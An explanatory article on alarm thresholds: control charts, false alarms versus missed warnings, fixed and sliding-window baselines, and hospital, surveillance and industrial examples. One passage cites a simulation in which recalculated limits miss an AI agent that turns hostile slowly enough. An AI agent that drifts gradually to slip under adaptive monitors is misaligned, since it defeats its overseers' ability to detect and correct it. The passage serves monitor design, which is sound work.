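# Adaptive Alarm Thresholds: Control Charts, Moving Baselines and the Balance Between False Alarms and Missed Warnings

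## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and control charts

An alarm threshold is the value of a monitored quantity beyond which a monitor raises an alarm. Hospitals set thresholds on heart rate, health departments on daily emergency department visits, factories on the dimensions of a part, and, more recently, researchers on the behaviour of deployed AI models. Many thresholds are fixed, but a monitor recalculates an adaptive threshold from recent data so that it follows changes in the baseline, which is the level and spread of readings that count as normal. The usual methods for this calculation come from statistical process control, which Walter Shewhart began to develop at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s to keep manufactured goods uniform.

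Any threshold can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when an alarm goes off though nothing that matters has changed. A missed warning occurs when a real danger triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late to act on. For a given measurement, moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, applied a range of heart rate thresholds to recordings from 1,077 hospital patients who wore sensors after major surgery or an emergency admission. Within 30 days, 326 of them had a serious adverse event, such as sepsis or a heart attack. A traditional threshold (more than 130 beats a minute, for at least an hour in total over a day) flagged 5% of the patients who went on to have an event and 4% of those who did not. A looser one (more than 108 beats a minute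 for at least 22 minutes) flagged 37% and 32%. The looser threshold therefore correctly flagged about 105 more patients and raised false alarms for about 210 more.

Those figures also show the limits of tuning, which cannot add information that the measurement lacks. At either setting, about a third of the flagged patients had an event, compared with 30% of all patients, so the staff learned almost nothing from an alarm. Heart rate alone was nearly useless for predicting events in general.

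Requiring a deviation to last longer before it triggers an alarm has much the same effect as raising the threshold. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, filters based on severity and duration sharply reduced the number of alerts. Three patients had a serious event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before those events, the unfiltered system produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts, while the filtered system produced 0, 3 and 8, leaving one patient with no alert in that period. Some of the removed alerts may have been noise, and three patients are too few to estimate how many real warnings the filters suppress.

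The range of outcomes open to whoever chooses the settings is very wide. Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, replayed recordings from 76 patients under home care through three sets of alarm rules, and varied how often the system took a reading and how heavily it smoothed the data. The same patients generated anywhere from 65 to 3,113 alarms. (The researchers worked for the company that makes the sensor.)

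A high threshold also delays warnings. Suppose a health department counts the patients who arrive at emergency departments each day with fever and a cough. As an outbreak grows, the count passes a low threshold days before it passes a high one, but it also passes the low one on more busy days without an outbreak. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, measures delay from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. This delay includes incubation, the decision to seek care, the transfer of records and the running of the detection algorithm, so the threshold affects only part of it. The framework lists lowering the threshold for investigation as one way to find outbreaks earlier, and includes investigating false alarms among the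 substantial costs of such systems.

The same trade-off appears in software monitoring. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of a monitor for clinical risk models, which estimate patients' chances of illness. The experimenters introduced an artificial drift, a gradual change in the monitored system or its data, and tried alarm thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations. The highest threshold eliminated false alarms in one group of patients. *KAISEN* presents this as a caution, because such a delayed alarm leaves a degraded model scoring patients in the meantime.

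### How many alarms are real

Two proportions describe a threshold's performance. Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm. Specificity is the share of uneventful periods that stay silent. Neither answers the question facing a nurse or an engineer who has just heard an alarm, which is how likely it is that something is wrong. That probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on a further number, the base rate at which events occur:

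$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

A hypothetical monitor checks once an hour for an event that occurs in one of every 1,000 hours. It raises an alarm in 90% of the hours with an event and in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the 100 hours with an event produce 90 alarms, and the other 99,900 hours produce 999. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%.

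Better sensitivity would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Catching every event would raise it only to 9%, whereas cutting the hourly false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When events are rare, nearly all hours have no event, so the share depends mainly on how often the monitor raises an alarm in those hours.

*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate of serious deterioration on hospital wards at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that rate, two-thirds of the alarms from a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity are real. Lowering the specificity to 96% halves that proportion to one-third.

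Romero-Brufau and colleagues also compare two illustrative scores. The first detects 85% of deteriorations and triggers 16 calls a day for every 100 patients on the ward, about one in nine of them for a patient who is deteriorating. The second detects 70% and triggers six calls a day, about one in three of them for a patient who is deteriorating. The first score does better on the C-statistic, a standard measure of how well a test separates the sick from the well across all possible thresholds. The researchers nonetheless judge the second more useful, because 16 calls a day would disrupt the ward's work and tend to produce alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or weakly to alarms after many that needed no action.

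A monitor can be useful even if its alarms have a low positive predictive value. In a diagnostic test, a value below 50% is generally unacceptable because most people with a positive result would be wrongly labelled. On a ward, an alarm only requires staff to look briefly at the patient. If the danger is death and a check takes a few minutes, two or even five checks for each real case may be worthwhile. The right threshold therefore depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed warnings, which differ between a ward and a production line.

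### Common and special causes

All of these calculations need a record of real events to estimate sensitivity. Often there is none, because the dangerous event is very rare or has never happened. Shewhart's approach instead uses a long record of ordinary operation to measure how far readings stray when nothing in particular is wrong.

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, illustrates the idea with handwriting. A person who tries to write the letter "a" the same way every time will fail, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and countless other small influences act on the hand. Yet the variation stays within a range, and one person's letters remain distinguishable from another's. Shewhart accordingly called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows a prediction, at least within limits, of how it will vary, so a controlled quantity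 still varies, but in a stable pattern.

Such a process is "in control", meaning that it shows only its usual random variation, which comes from many small influences that are always present. Shewhart's paper *Quality Control Charts* calls these influences chance or non-assignable causes, and gives humidity, temperature, machine wear and the condition of the workers as examples. An assignable cause is one that a person could find and remove, such as a broken tool or a bad batch of material. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to spread these methods, called the two kinds common causes and special causes in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), and those names have since become standard.

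The two kinds of variation call for different action. A special cause deserves investigation, but a search for the reason behind one high reading in common-cause variation will find nothing that was not also present on the low days, and reducing that variation means changing the process as a whole. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online textbook on statistical process control, describes the two alarm errors in Shewhart's terms. A false alarm treats common-cause variation as special and wastes effort on a search, while a missed warning treats special-cause variation as common and leaves the fault in place. Investigating every fluctuation maximises the losses from false alarms, and investigating none maximises the losses from missed warnings.

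### The Shewhart chart and its two phases

Shewhart's tool for telling the causes apart was the control chart, a plot of readings over time with limits that come from the process's own past variation. A line at the mean runs through the middle of the chart. An upper and a lower limit lie three standard deviations on either side, where the standard deviation measures the typical distance of a reading from the mean:

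$$\text{limits} = \hat{\mu} \pm 3\hat{\sigma}$$

The hats mark estimates. Nobody knows the true mean and standard deviation of a process, so users of the chart work in two phases, which the textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes. In Phase I they calculate preliminary limits from a batch of past readings and check that the process was in control during that time. If readings outside the limits turn out to have a special cause, they usually drop those readings and recalculate. In Phase II they keep the limits and compare each new reading with them as it arrives.

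Suppose that in a baseline period an emergency department receives an average of 200 patients a day, with a standard deviation of 14. The limits are then 158 and 242. A day with 230 patients is busy but unremarkable, and a day with 250 is a signal to look for a reason. Buehler and colleagues stress that a statistical deviation from a baseline can trigger an investigation, but confirming an outbreak takes judgement about the disease, its severity and what anyone could do about it.

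Phase II monitoring depends on the quality of the Phase I baseline. If the baseline period was unusually noisy, the estimated standard deviation is large, the limits are wide, and real changes pass unnoticed. The *KAISEN* tests contain a small example. The monitor tracked how unevenly a model's errors fell across groups of patients and set its threshold from the early readings in each cohort. The cohort with the noisiest early readings received the highest threshold, 0.33 against 0.29 in a quieter one, and its later shift was the hardest to see.

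If readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 99.73% of them fall within three standard deviations of the mean, so an ordinary reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside these limits. *What are Control Charts?*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the accepted level of risk purely arbitrary and leaves it to the management of each quality programme. Shewhart chose three standard deviations largely for economic reasons, because he thought they struck a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed faults, given the cost of looking for a fault that is not there.

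### How long until an alarm

A chance of 0.27% per reading sounds negligible, but a monitor takes many readings. A more telling measure is the average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm. It follows from the chance of an alarm at a single reading, *p*, provided that the readings are independent of one another. Call the average run length *L*. The monitor takes one reading. With probability *p* the alarm sounds and the wait is over. With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the expected wait from that point is *L* all over again. So

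$$L = 1 + (1-p)L, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L = \frac{1}{p}.$$

For a process in control, *p* is 0.0027 and the average run length is about 370 readings. That means a false alarm about once a year with one reading a day, or about every six hours with one reading a minute. A ward that takes hourly readings from 100 patients makes 2,400 comparisons a day, so it should expect six or seven false alarms daily even if every patient is stable.

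The time to the first false alarm also varies widely around the average. Half of first false alarms occur within about 256 readings, and almost a quarter within the first 100. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the limits are badly set.

The same formula gives the detection delay. If the mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean instead of three. The chance that a reading exceeds it is about 2.3%, so the average wait is about 44 readings. If the mean rises by three standard deviations, it equals the upper limit, so half of all readings exceed the limit and the average wait is two readings. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a guide to a statistics package, gives 43.89 and 2.0 for these two waits. The chart is very slow to detect smaller shifts. JMP, another software maker, lists average waits of 155 readings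 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 281 for a quarter.

In the example emergency department, a lasting rise of 42 patients a day would trigger an alarm within about two days. A lasting rise of 14 a day would take about six weeks to trigger one, and an outbreak might be over by then.

Narrower limits shorten the delay at a steep price. The table gives average run lengths for normally distributed, independent readings.

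| Distance of limits from the mean | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Readings to detect a shift of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 2 |
| 4 standard deviations | 15,800 | 740 | 6 |

Limits at three standard deviations are better than limits at two for detecting large, sudden changes. They delay the alarm by less than one reading and make false alarms about 17 times rarer. No setting works well for small changes, because limits tight enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation within a week of daily readings also produce a false alarm about every three weeks. Supplementary rules can help, such as an alarm after an unusually long run of readings on one side of the mean, but each one adds false alarms.

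The figure of 370 also assumes that readings are normally distributed and independent, and real data often violate both assumptions. Counts of rare events are skewed. In a NIST example, the count averages 0.8 and the upper limit is 3.48, so four or more cases raise an alarm. The chance of that is 0.009, which means a false alarm about every 110 days if the count is daily. In a factory, successive measurements often resemble each other, so they are not independent. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) reports that classical charts on one plant's data would have stopped the production line far more often than the plant's existing rules did.

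### What counts as normal when normal moves

The Shewhart chart compares current data with a baseline period, on the assumption that the baseline remains the right standard. This assumption is reasonable for a machine that stamps out identical parts. It is less reasonable in health care, because emergency departments fill up every winter and on particular days of the week, cities grow, and patients differ from one another.

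*Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* describes a patient who arrives with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a resting rate of 130 to 140 beats a minute. Alarm limits of 50 and 130, which seem sensible for adults in general, would produce a stream of alarms about a condition the staff already know of, and the lower limit would not signal a successful treatment. Limits of 100 and 150 would mark both recovery and deterioration, but would temporarily treat an unhealthy heart rate as normal. Control limits describe how a process has been behaving, so a process can be in control at a dangerous level.

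Moving baselines can miss gradual changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another. Limits set from a fixed period triggered repeated alarms as the agents learned legitimately. Limits recalculated from recent readings avoided most of those alarms but failed to detect an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that some version of this trade-off applies to every monitor.

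Practitioners have given five main answers to the question of what should count as normal. The first is to fix the baseline during a period of good performance, so that any later departure needs an explanation. The second is to recalculate the baseline continually from a sliding window, the most recent fixed number of readings, so that the limits keep up with legitimate change. The third is to predict each reading with a model that accounts for factors such as the season, the day of the week or the particular patient, and to raise an alarm when the actual reading strays from the prediction. The fourth focuses less on where the baseline sits than on how evidence builds up, and uses cumulative sum (CUSUM) and exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) charts, which combine many readings to reveal small shifts that no single reading would. The fifth is that the threshold matters less than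 the response, and that effort is better spent on who hears the alarm and what they can do about it.

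## The case for limits that stay fixed

Defenders of fixed limits hold that a control chart needs a standard that does not change with the readings. Baudin (2024), in *True And False Alarms in Quality Control*, quotes this view from Donald Wheeler, a consulting statistician who has long taught Shewhart's methods. Wheeler treats each new reading as a test of whether the process has changed since the baseline period. Limits that move with the readings weaken this test, because they loosen as the process gets worse. JMP's *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now* describes users who let the limits recalculate with every reading as "unknowingly disabling the alarm system".

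Fixed limits are not permanent, however. Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, would revise them once they no longer reflect how the process behaves, which is a matter of judgement. To guide that judgement, Wheeler passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Are the data behaving in a clearly different way from before?
2. Does anyone know why?
3. Is the change welcome?
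4. Do the people in charge intend and expect it to last?

New limits are justified if the data are behaving differently and the change is explained, welcome and likely to last. They should be calculated from the readings since the change. If the data are not behaving differently, the old limits still work. If the change is unexplained, unwelcome or unlikely to last, staff should keep the old limits and look for the cause of the change or remove it.

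Suppose the emergency department with 200 patients a day opens a same-day clinic next door, and visits settle at 170. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the department recalculates its limits. If visits instead rise to 230 because a neighbouring hospital has closed, the change is unwelcome, so under the rule the limits should stay. That is awkward because the department cannot reverse the closure.

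*Making data count* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2019) gives English hospitals a slightly different rule. Its flow chart allows new limits after a statistically significant change, for better or worse, if staff can identify a real change in the process that explains it and the new level has lasted long enough. A hospital that has deteriorated for a known reason could therefore adopt the worse performance as its baseline, which Regier's third question would prevent.

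The guide illustrates the risks of recalculating limits too late or too early with dice scores that stand for successful patient outcomes. The first 15 scores are ordinary rolls, which average 3.5. The next 12 have 20 added, as if a new treatment were working, and average 23.5. The last three average 15, as if part of the benefit had been lost. An analyst who never recalculates sees the last three scores far above the original limits and mistakes them for continued success. Another recalculates from the first four scores after the improvement, and the chart then signals in three later weeks although the dice have not changed. The guide recommends confirming with the treatment team that the improvement is established, then recalculating from the date it began, which exposes the later fall.

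How analysts measure the spread also matters. Wheeler, like NHS England and NHS Improvement, rejects the ordinary standard deviation of all the readings and uses the average change from one reading to the next. For the first 27 dice scores, the ordinary standard deviation would be about 10, because it counts the jump of 20 as normal variation. That would give limits of about −18 and 43, with no score outside them. The average change is only about 2.6, which gives limits of about 5 and 19 and puts nearly every score outside. Using the average change therefore makes a baseline that accidentally spans a real change much less likely to hide it.

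New limits also take time to establish. Wheeler considers them fairly firm after 15 to 20 readings and sees little point in revising them after 50. Until the limits are firm, analysts can use temporary ones, and if only the level has moved, they can combine the new level with the old spread.

Practitioners have no agreed schedule for checking whether the limits still fit. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, propose a "Phase III" of regular maintenance but leave the definition of "regularly" to future research. They suggest that a rise in false alarms could prompt a review. This would catch limits that have become too tight, but not limits that have become too wide, because those produce fewer alarms.

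Even correct limits can become less useful as a process improves. Baudin imagines a factory that measures 1,000 parts a day and at first gets 100 true alarms and 2.7 false ones. If engineers keep removing the causes of trouble, the true alarms might fall to five a day within a year, while the false ones stay at 2.7. The share of true alarms would drop from 97% to 65% with no change in the limits. Baudin concludes that the factory should switch to other methods of quality control. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards body ASTM, would widen the limits until the number of false alarms is manageable, without letting them come close to a known failure mode.

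### Limits that mark a consequence

In oil refining, chemicals and other process industries, engineers set alarm limits by starting from how the plant can fail. An alarm signals that an operator needs to act before equipment is damaged, material escapes or an automatic system shuts the plant down. The right limit depends on the equipment and on how fast people can respond, neither of which changes because recent readings have been high.

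In Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, Nick Sands, a co-chair of the committee behind the main American alarm standard, says engineers justify an alarm by asking whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator needs to respond. They set the limit by comparing the time available before the consequence occurs with the longest time an operator might take to respond.

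Suppose a tank overflows at 100% of its capacity and can fill by 1% a minute. If an operator may need 15 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve, the alarm limit can be no higher than 85%. The tank usually stands at 60%, with a standard deviation of 3%, but over several months the staff let that level creep up to 80%. A limit set three standard deviations above the recent average would rise from 69% to 89%, leaving the operator 11 minutes instead of the 15 that may be needed.

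In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with a reactor, a distillation column, 22 alarms and 11 separate safety functions that act automatically. In 18 of their 20 fault scenarios, the plant stopped if nobody intervened. When the column's condenser loses cooling, for example, pressure builds until it can trigger a protective shutdown. An alarm on that pressure is useful only if it sounds early enough for an operator to act before the shutdown.

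Two standards cover the management of such alarms. The American one, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is published by the International Society of Automation (ISA) and usually called ISA-18.2. The first edition appeared in 2009. By mid-2026 ISA had announced no edition newer than the 2016 revision, although its alarm committee had begun work on a third. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), a second edition with a stability date of 2027. Many plants also use a British guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition.

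Under ISA-18.2, engineers compare each proposed alarm with criteria the plant has already written down. If the alarm qualifies, they record its limit, its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the action the operator should take. Proposed changes to existing alarms go through the same process, and the standard's life cycle also includes management of change and audit. *The importance and role of management of change* notes that a single review of a plant's alarms can produce tens of thousands of changes, and calls for an auditable process to manage them. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) says that without such a process, settings change from one operator to the next.

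These rules allow a plant to approve a separate limit for each operating state and switch between them. The right limit may differ between start-up and full production, and Siemens attributes some alarms that stay on for more than a day to limits that do not reflect the difference. Engineers still choose every value in advance, and recent readings do not change it.

### Making a fixed limit quieter

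An alarm can be a nuisance even when its limit is in the right place, because a reading that hovers near the limit may cross it many times an hour. Engineers have two standard remedies that leave the limit unchanged.

The first is hysteresis, which plant engineers call a deadband. The alarm sounds at one level and clears only at a safer one. Suppose a temperature alarm has a limit of 80 °C, and readings a minute apart are 79.6, 80.2, 79.7, 80.3, 79.5, 80.1, 79.2, 78.4 and 77.8. Without a deadband, the alarm sounds three times. With a deadband of 2 °C, it sounds once, at 80.2, and clears at 77.8, the first reading below 78 °C.

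The deadband delays the all-clear, here by two minutes, but not the first warning. During those two minutes, another rise triggers no new alarm. If the temperature fell to 78.5 and then climbed to 85, the operator would see only the old alarm, perhaps already acknowledged. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for industrial software, includes a timer that reactivates a standing alarm.

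The usual starting values for an alarm deadband are small. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists 5% for flow, 2% for pressure and level, and 1% for temperature, and credits the EEMUA guide. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* gives the same figures except for level, where it recommends 5%. Octave, a software company, also reports that almost every plant has hundreds of sensors with the deadband set to zero, so setting one may be a simple, untried remedy for many nuisance alarms.

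The second remedy is an on-delay, which holds back the alarm until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time. The OPC Foundation gives the example of an electric motor, which normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts but has a problem if the current stays high.

An on-delay postpones real warnings. Suppose the same temperature alarm has an on-delay of five minutes, and the equipment suffers damage at 90 °C. If the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, it takes 20 minutes to go from the limit to the damage point, and the operator has 15 minutes left when the alarm sounds. If it rises by two degrees a minute, the alarm sounds just as the damage begins. The faster the temperature rises, the larger the share of the available time lost to the delay. A reading that dips below the limit every four minutes never triggers the alarm at all, because each dip restarts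 the delay. The duration filters on home patients' monitors carry the same risk.

### When the patients change

Neither remedy helps if readings move beyond the limit and stay there for a legitimate reason, as they did when the AI agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation learned from one another. The same problem arose in American hospitals in spring 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals commonly set it to raise an alert at a score of 6 out of 100.

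Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems before and after their first COVID-19 cases. They applied a threshold of 6 throughout and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. The patient numbers are the total in hospital, not new admissions.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
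|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, patient numbers fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many.

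Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new patients, the model's errors on an unfamiliar disease, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

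A defender of fixed limits can reply that the hospitals needed people who understood the change to make and record a prompt decision, and that a threshold drifting by itself would have been no better. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers and head of the university health system's clinical intelligence committee, makes a similar recommendation, describing governance of clinical AI as a first step towards real-time guidance when alerts surge.

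The usual conditions for setting new limits would not have led to a clear decision, however. The change was obvious and its broad cause was known, but it was unwelcome and nobody could say how long it would last. Under Regier's questions, the thresholds should therefore have stayed the same while staff removed the cause, but no hospital could remove it. The NHS flow chart would have permitted new limits once the change had lasted. But on the average timeline, the share of patients with alerts rose sharply only in the third week. A hospital that acted when Michigan did would have had one or two weeks of daily figures, fewer than the 15 to 20 readings that Wheeler prefers. A temporary baseline of 15%, based on the third week, would have been out of date a week later.

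The hospitals would also have had to suppress more than half of the 1,363 daily alerts to bring the share of patients with alerts back to 9%. That would have been sensible if the extra alerts were false but dangerous if they were true, and recording who approved the new threshold would not have shown which they were. The model was already weak. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an evaluation at one large hospital in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. With a higher threshold, it would have raised fewer alerts and missed even more patients. Human re-baselining would not have solved these problems, though it could have kept some warnings running, whereas Michigan's pause stopped them all.

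Epic has since replaced the model. Hospitals now test the second version on local patients and then choose their own threshold, and they can have the model adjusted to their data, so some re-baselining is part of normal use. False alerts remain common. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospital stays, using the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they judged the predictions hour by hour.

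Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce repeated alerts. The C-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This was probably because early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis, much as a standing alarm with a wide deadband can hide a second rise.

The defenders' reply is stronger when the population changes slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that researchers fitted to intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied unchanged to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than before and raised seven more false alarms. A change over that many years leaves ample time for a careful review, if someone does one.

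In practice, fixed limits may go unrevised even when the process changes. A reader's comment under Wheeler's *When Should We Compute New Limits?* (2012) describes suppliers whose processes changed as staff came and went, until their control charts were "industrial wallpaper". Customers who discovered this made all their suppliers review their limits on a regular schedule, including those that already revised them only for a known cause.

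## The case for limits that follow recent data

The customers who required their suppliers to review control limits on a schedule had recognised that a baseline can go out of date unnoticed. A sliding window goes much further by recalculating the limits at every reading, without anyone having to check whether the old ones still fit.

Limits that follow recent data are most clearly needed where the normal level changes a lot. In the example emergency department, an average of 200 patients a day gives an upper limit of 242. Suppose 200 is the summer average and it rises to 260 every winter. Even in an ordinary winter, about nine days in ten in January would then exceed the limit and set off false alarms. If the department instead used a limit of 302, set in winter, a summer outbreak would have to bring in more than 100 extra patients a day to trigger an alarm, so smaller outbreaks could be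 missed.

Seasons are only one cause of such movement. The load on a mobile network changes by the hour, bearings vibrate more as they age, and the AI agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation behaved differently as they learned. A new testing policy can raise the number of reported cases of a disease even when the disease has not become more common.

Staff can review the limits on a few charts by hand, but many monitoring systems track thousands of quantities. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) studied BioSense, a US national surveillance system that sorted medical visits into 11 groups of symptoms. Their data from 308 military facilities could yield up to 3,388 series, too many for staff to ask Regier's four questions about each one every season.

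Some fields also have no ideal level at which to fix a limit. A health department has no intended number of infections comparable to the intended diameter of a manufactured part. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) reports that major outbreaks of the disease occur about every four years in Western Australia, and that case numbers often stay high for six months afterwards. Any choice of "normal" years would therefore be debatable. A sliding window avoids that choice by testing only whether today's reading is unusual compared with the recent past.

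### How a sliding window sets the limit

The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Take the last *w* readings before the new one.
2. Calculate their mean and standard deviation.
3. Set the limit at the mean plus *k* standard deviations.
4. Compare the new reading with the limit, and raise an alarm if it is higher.
5. Slide the window forward by one reading, so that the newest enters and the oldest leaves, and start again.

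In symbols, the limit for the reading at time *t* is

$$L_t = \bar{x}_t + k\,s_t, \qquad \bar{x}_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=1}^{w} x_{t-i}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{1}{w-1}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\left(x_{t-i}-\bar{x}_t\right)^2.$$

A monitor that also watches for falls has a second limit at the mean minus *k* standard deviations.

*k* determines how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. As on a fixed chart, a larger *k* means fewer false alarms but more missed warnings. In some software, the user instead sets α, the chance that an ordinary reading exceeds the limit. Researchers who built a dengue warning system for Brazil tried α values of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.10, which correspond to a *k* of about 3.1, 1.6 and 1.3 if readings are normally distributed.

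The window length *w* determines how fast the baseline follows a change. If readings rise steadily, the mean of the last *w* readings equals the level (*w* + 1)/2 readings ago, so a seven-day mean lags by four days and a 28-day mean by 14.5 days. If the emergency department gains one patient a day during the autumn, the seven-day mean is only four patients too low, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 14. The 28-day mean is 14.5 patients too low, just over one standard deviation, so ordinary days come much closer to the limit.

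A window as short as seven readings gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the limit fluctuates even when nothing has changed, and the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the rate expected for the chosen *k*. When Tokars and colleagues lengthened the window from seven days to 28, the standard deviation became steadier, although the predicted daily count became no more accurate. With the same overall number of alerts, they detected more of the artificial one-day increases that they had added to the data.

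Peel Public Health, a health unit in Ontario, had to choose a window length and an alert limit for a system that tracks emergency visits during hot weather. Its staff had been judging graphs by eye, and many said in interviews that they could not tell which days were unusual without thresholds. Colyer, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation and enhancement of Peel Public Health's … surveillance system*, started from an existing rule with a 14-day window and an alert at three standard deviations. They lengthened the window to 30 days to smooth out anomalies and added a second alert at two standard deviations. If counts were normally distributed and the baseline exact, ordinary days would exceed the lower limit about once in 44 days and the higher limit about once in 740. Colyer and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts often flag changes of no concern.

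### A system for places with little history

The best-known sliding-window method in public health is the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the CDC web page *Early Aberration Reporting System* (2006), EARS began as a way to watch for bioterrorism at large events. It started to become a standard tool in New York and the Washington area after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

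Most earlier methods needed at least five years of past data (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005, *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*). When letters containing anthrax arrived in the US mail in autumn 2001, health departments wanted a method they could use at once, and the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) could start after about a week. EARS also suited "drop in" surveillance, a temporary watch around an event such as the Olympic Games (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*).

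EARS has three variants. C1 takes its baseline from the previous seven days. C2 also uses seven days, but leaves a gap of two days between them and the current day. This gap is a guard band, which keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. Both variants measure how many standard deviations the current count lies above the baseline mean, and raise an alarm above 3:

$$C_1(t) = \frac{x_t - \text{mean}(x_{t-7},\dots,x_{t-1})}{\text{sd}(x_{t-7},\dots,x_{t-1})}, \qquad C_2(t) = \frac{x_t - \text{mean}(x_{t-9},\dots,x_{t-3})}{\text{sd}(x_{t-9},\dots,x_{t-3})}.$$

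Hutwagner and colleagues describe these as cumulative sum methods, but Fricker and colleagues point out that C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline, because neither adds up evidence from one day to the next.

Suppose a clinic records these counts of patients with fever on days 1 to 11: 11, 10, 10, 12, 9, 11, 13, 10, 12, 16, 17. For day 10, C1 uses the counts from days 3 to 9, which have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The limit is 11 + 3 × 1.41, or about 15.2, so the count of 16 raises an alarm.

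| Day | Count | C1 baseline | C1 limit | C1 alarm | C2 baseline | C2 limit | C2 alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | Days 3–9 | 15.2 | Yes | Days 1–7 | 14.9 | Yes |
| 11 | 17 | Days 4–10 | 18.7 | No | Days 2–8 | 14.9 | Yes |

On day 11 the count is higher, at 17, but C1 raises no alarm because the earlier count of 16 is now in its baseline. The baseline mean has risen by less than one patient, but the standard deviation has risen from 1.41 to 2.27, which accounts for three-quarters of the increase in the limit. C2's baseline ends on day 8, so its limit stays at about 14.9 and the count of 17 raises an alarm.

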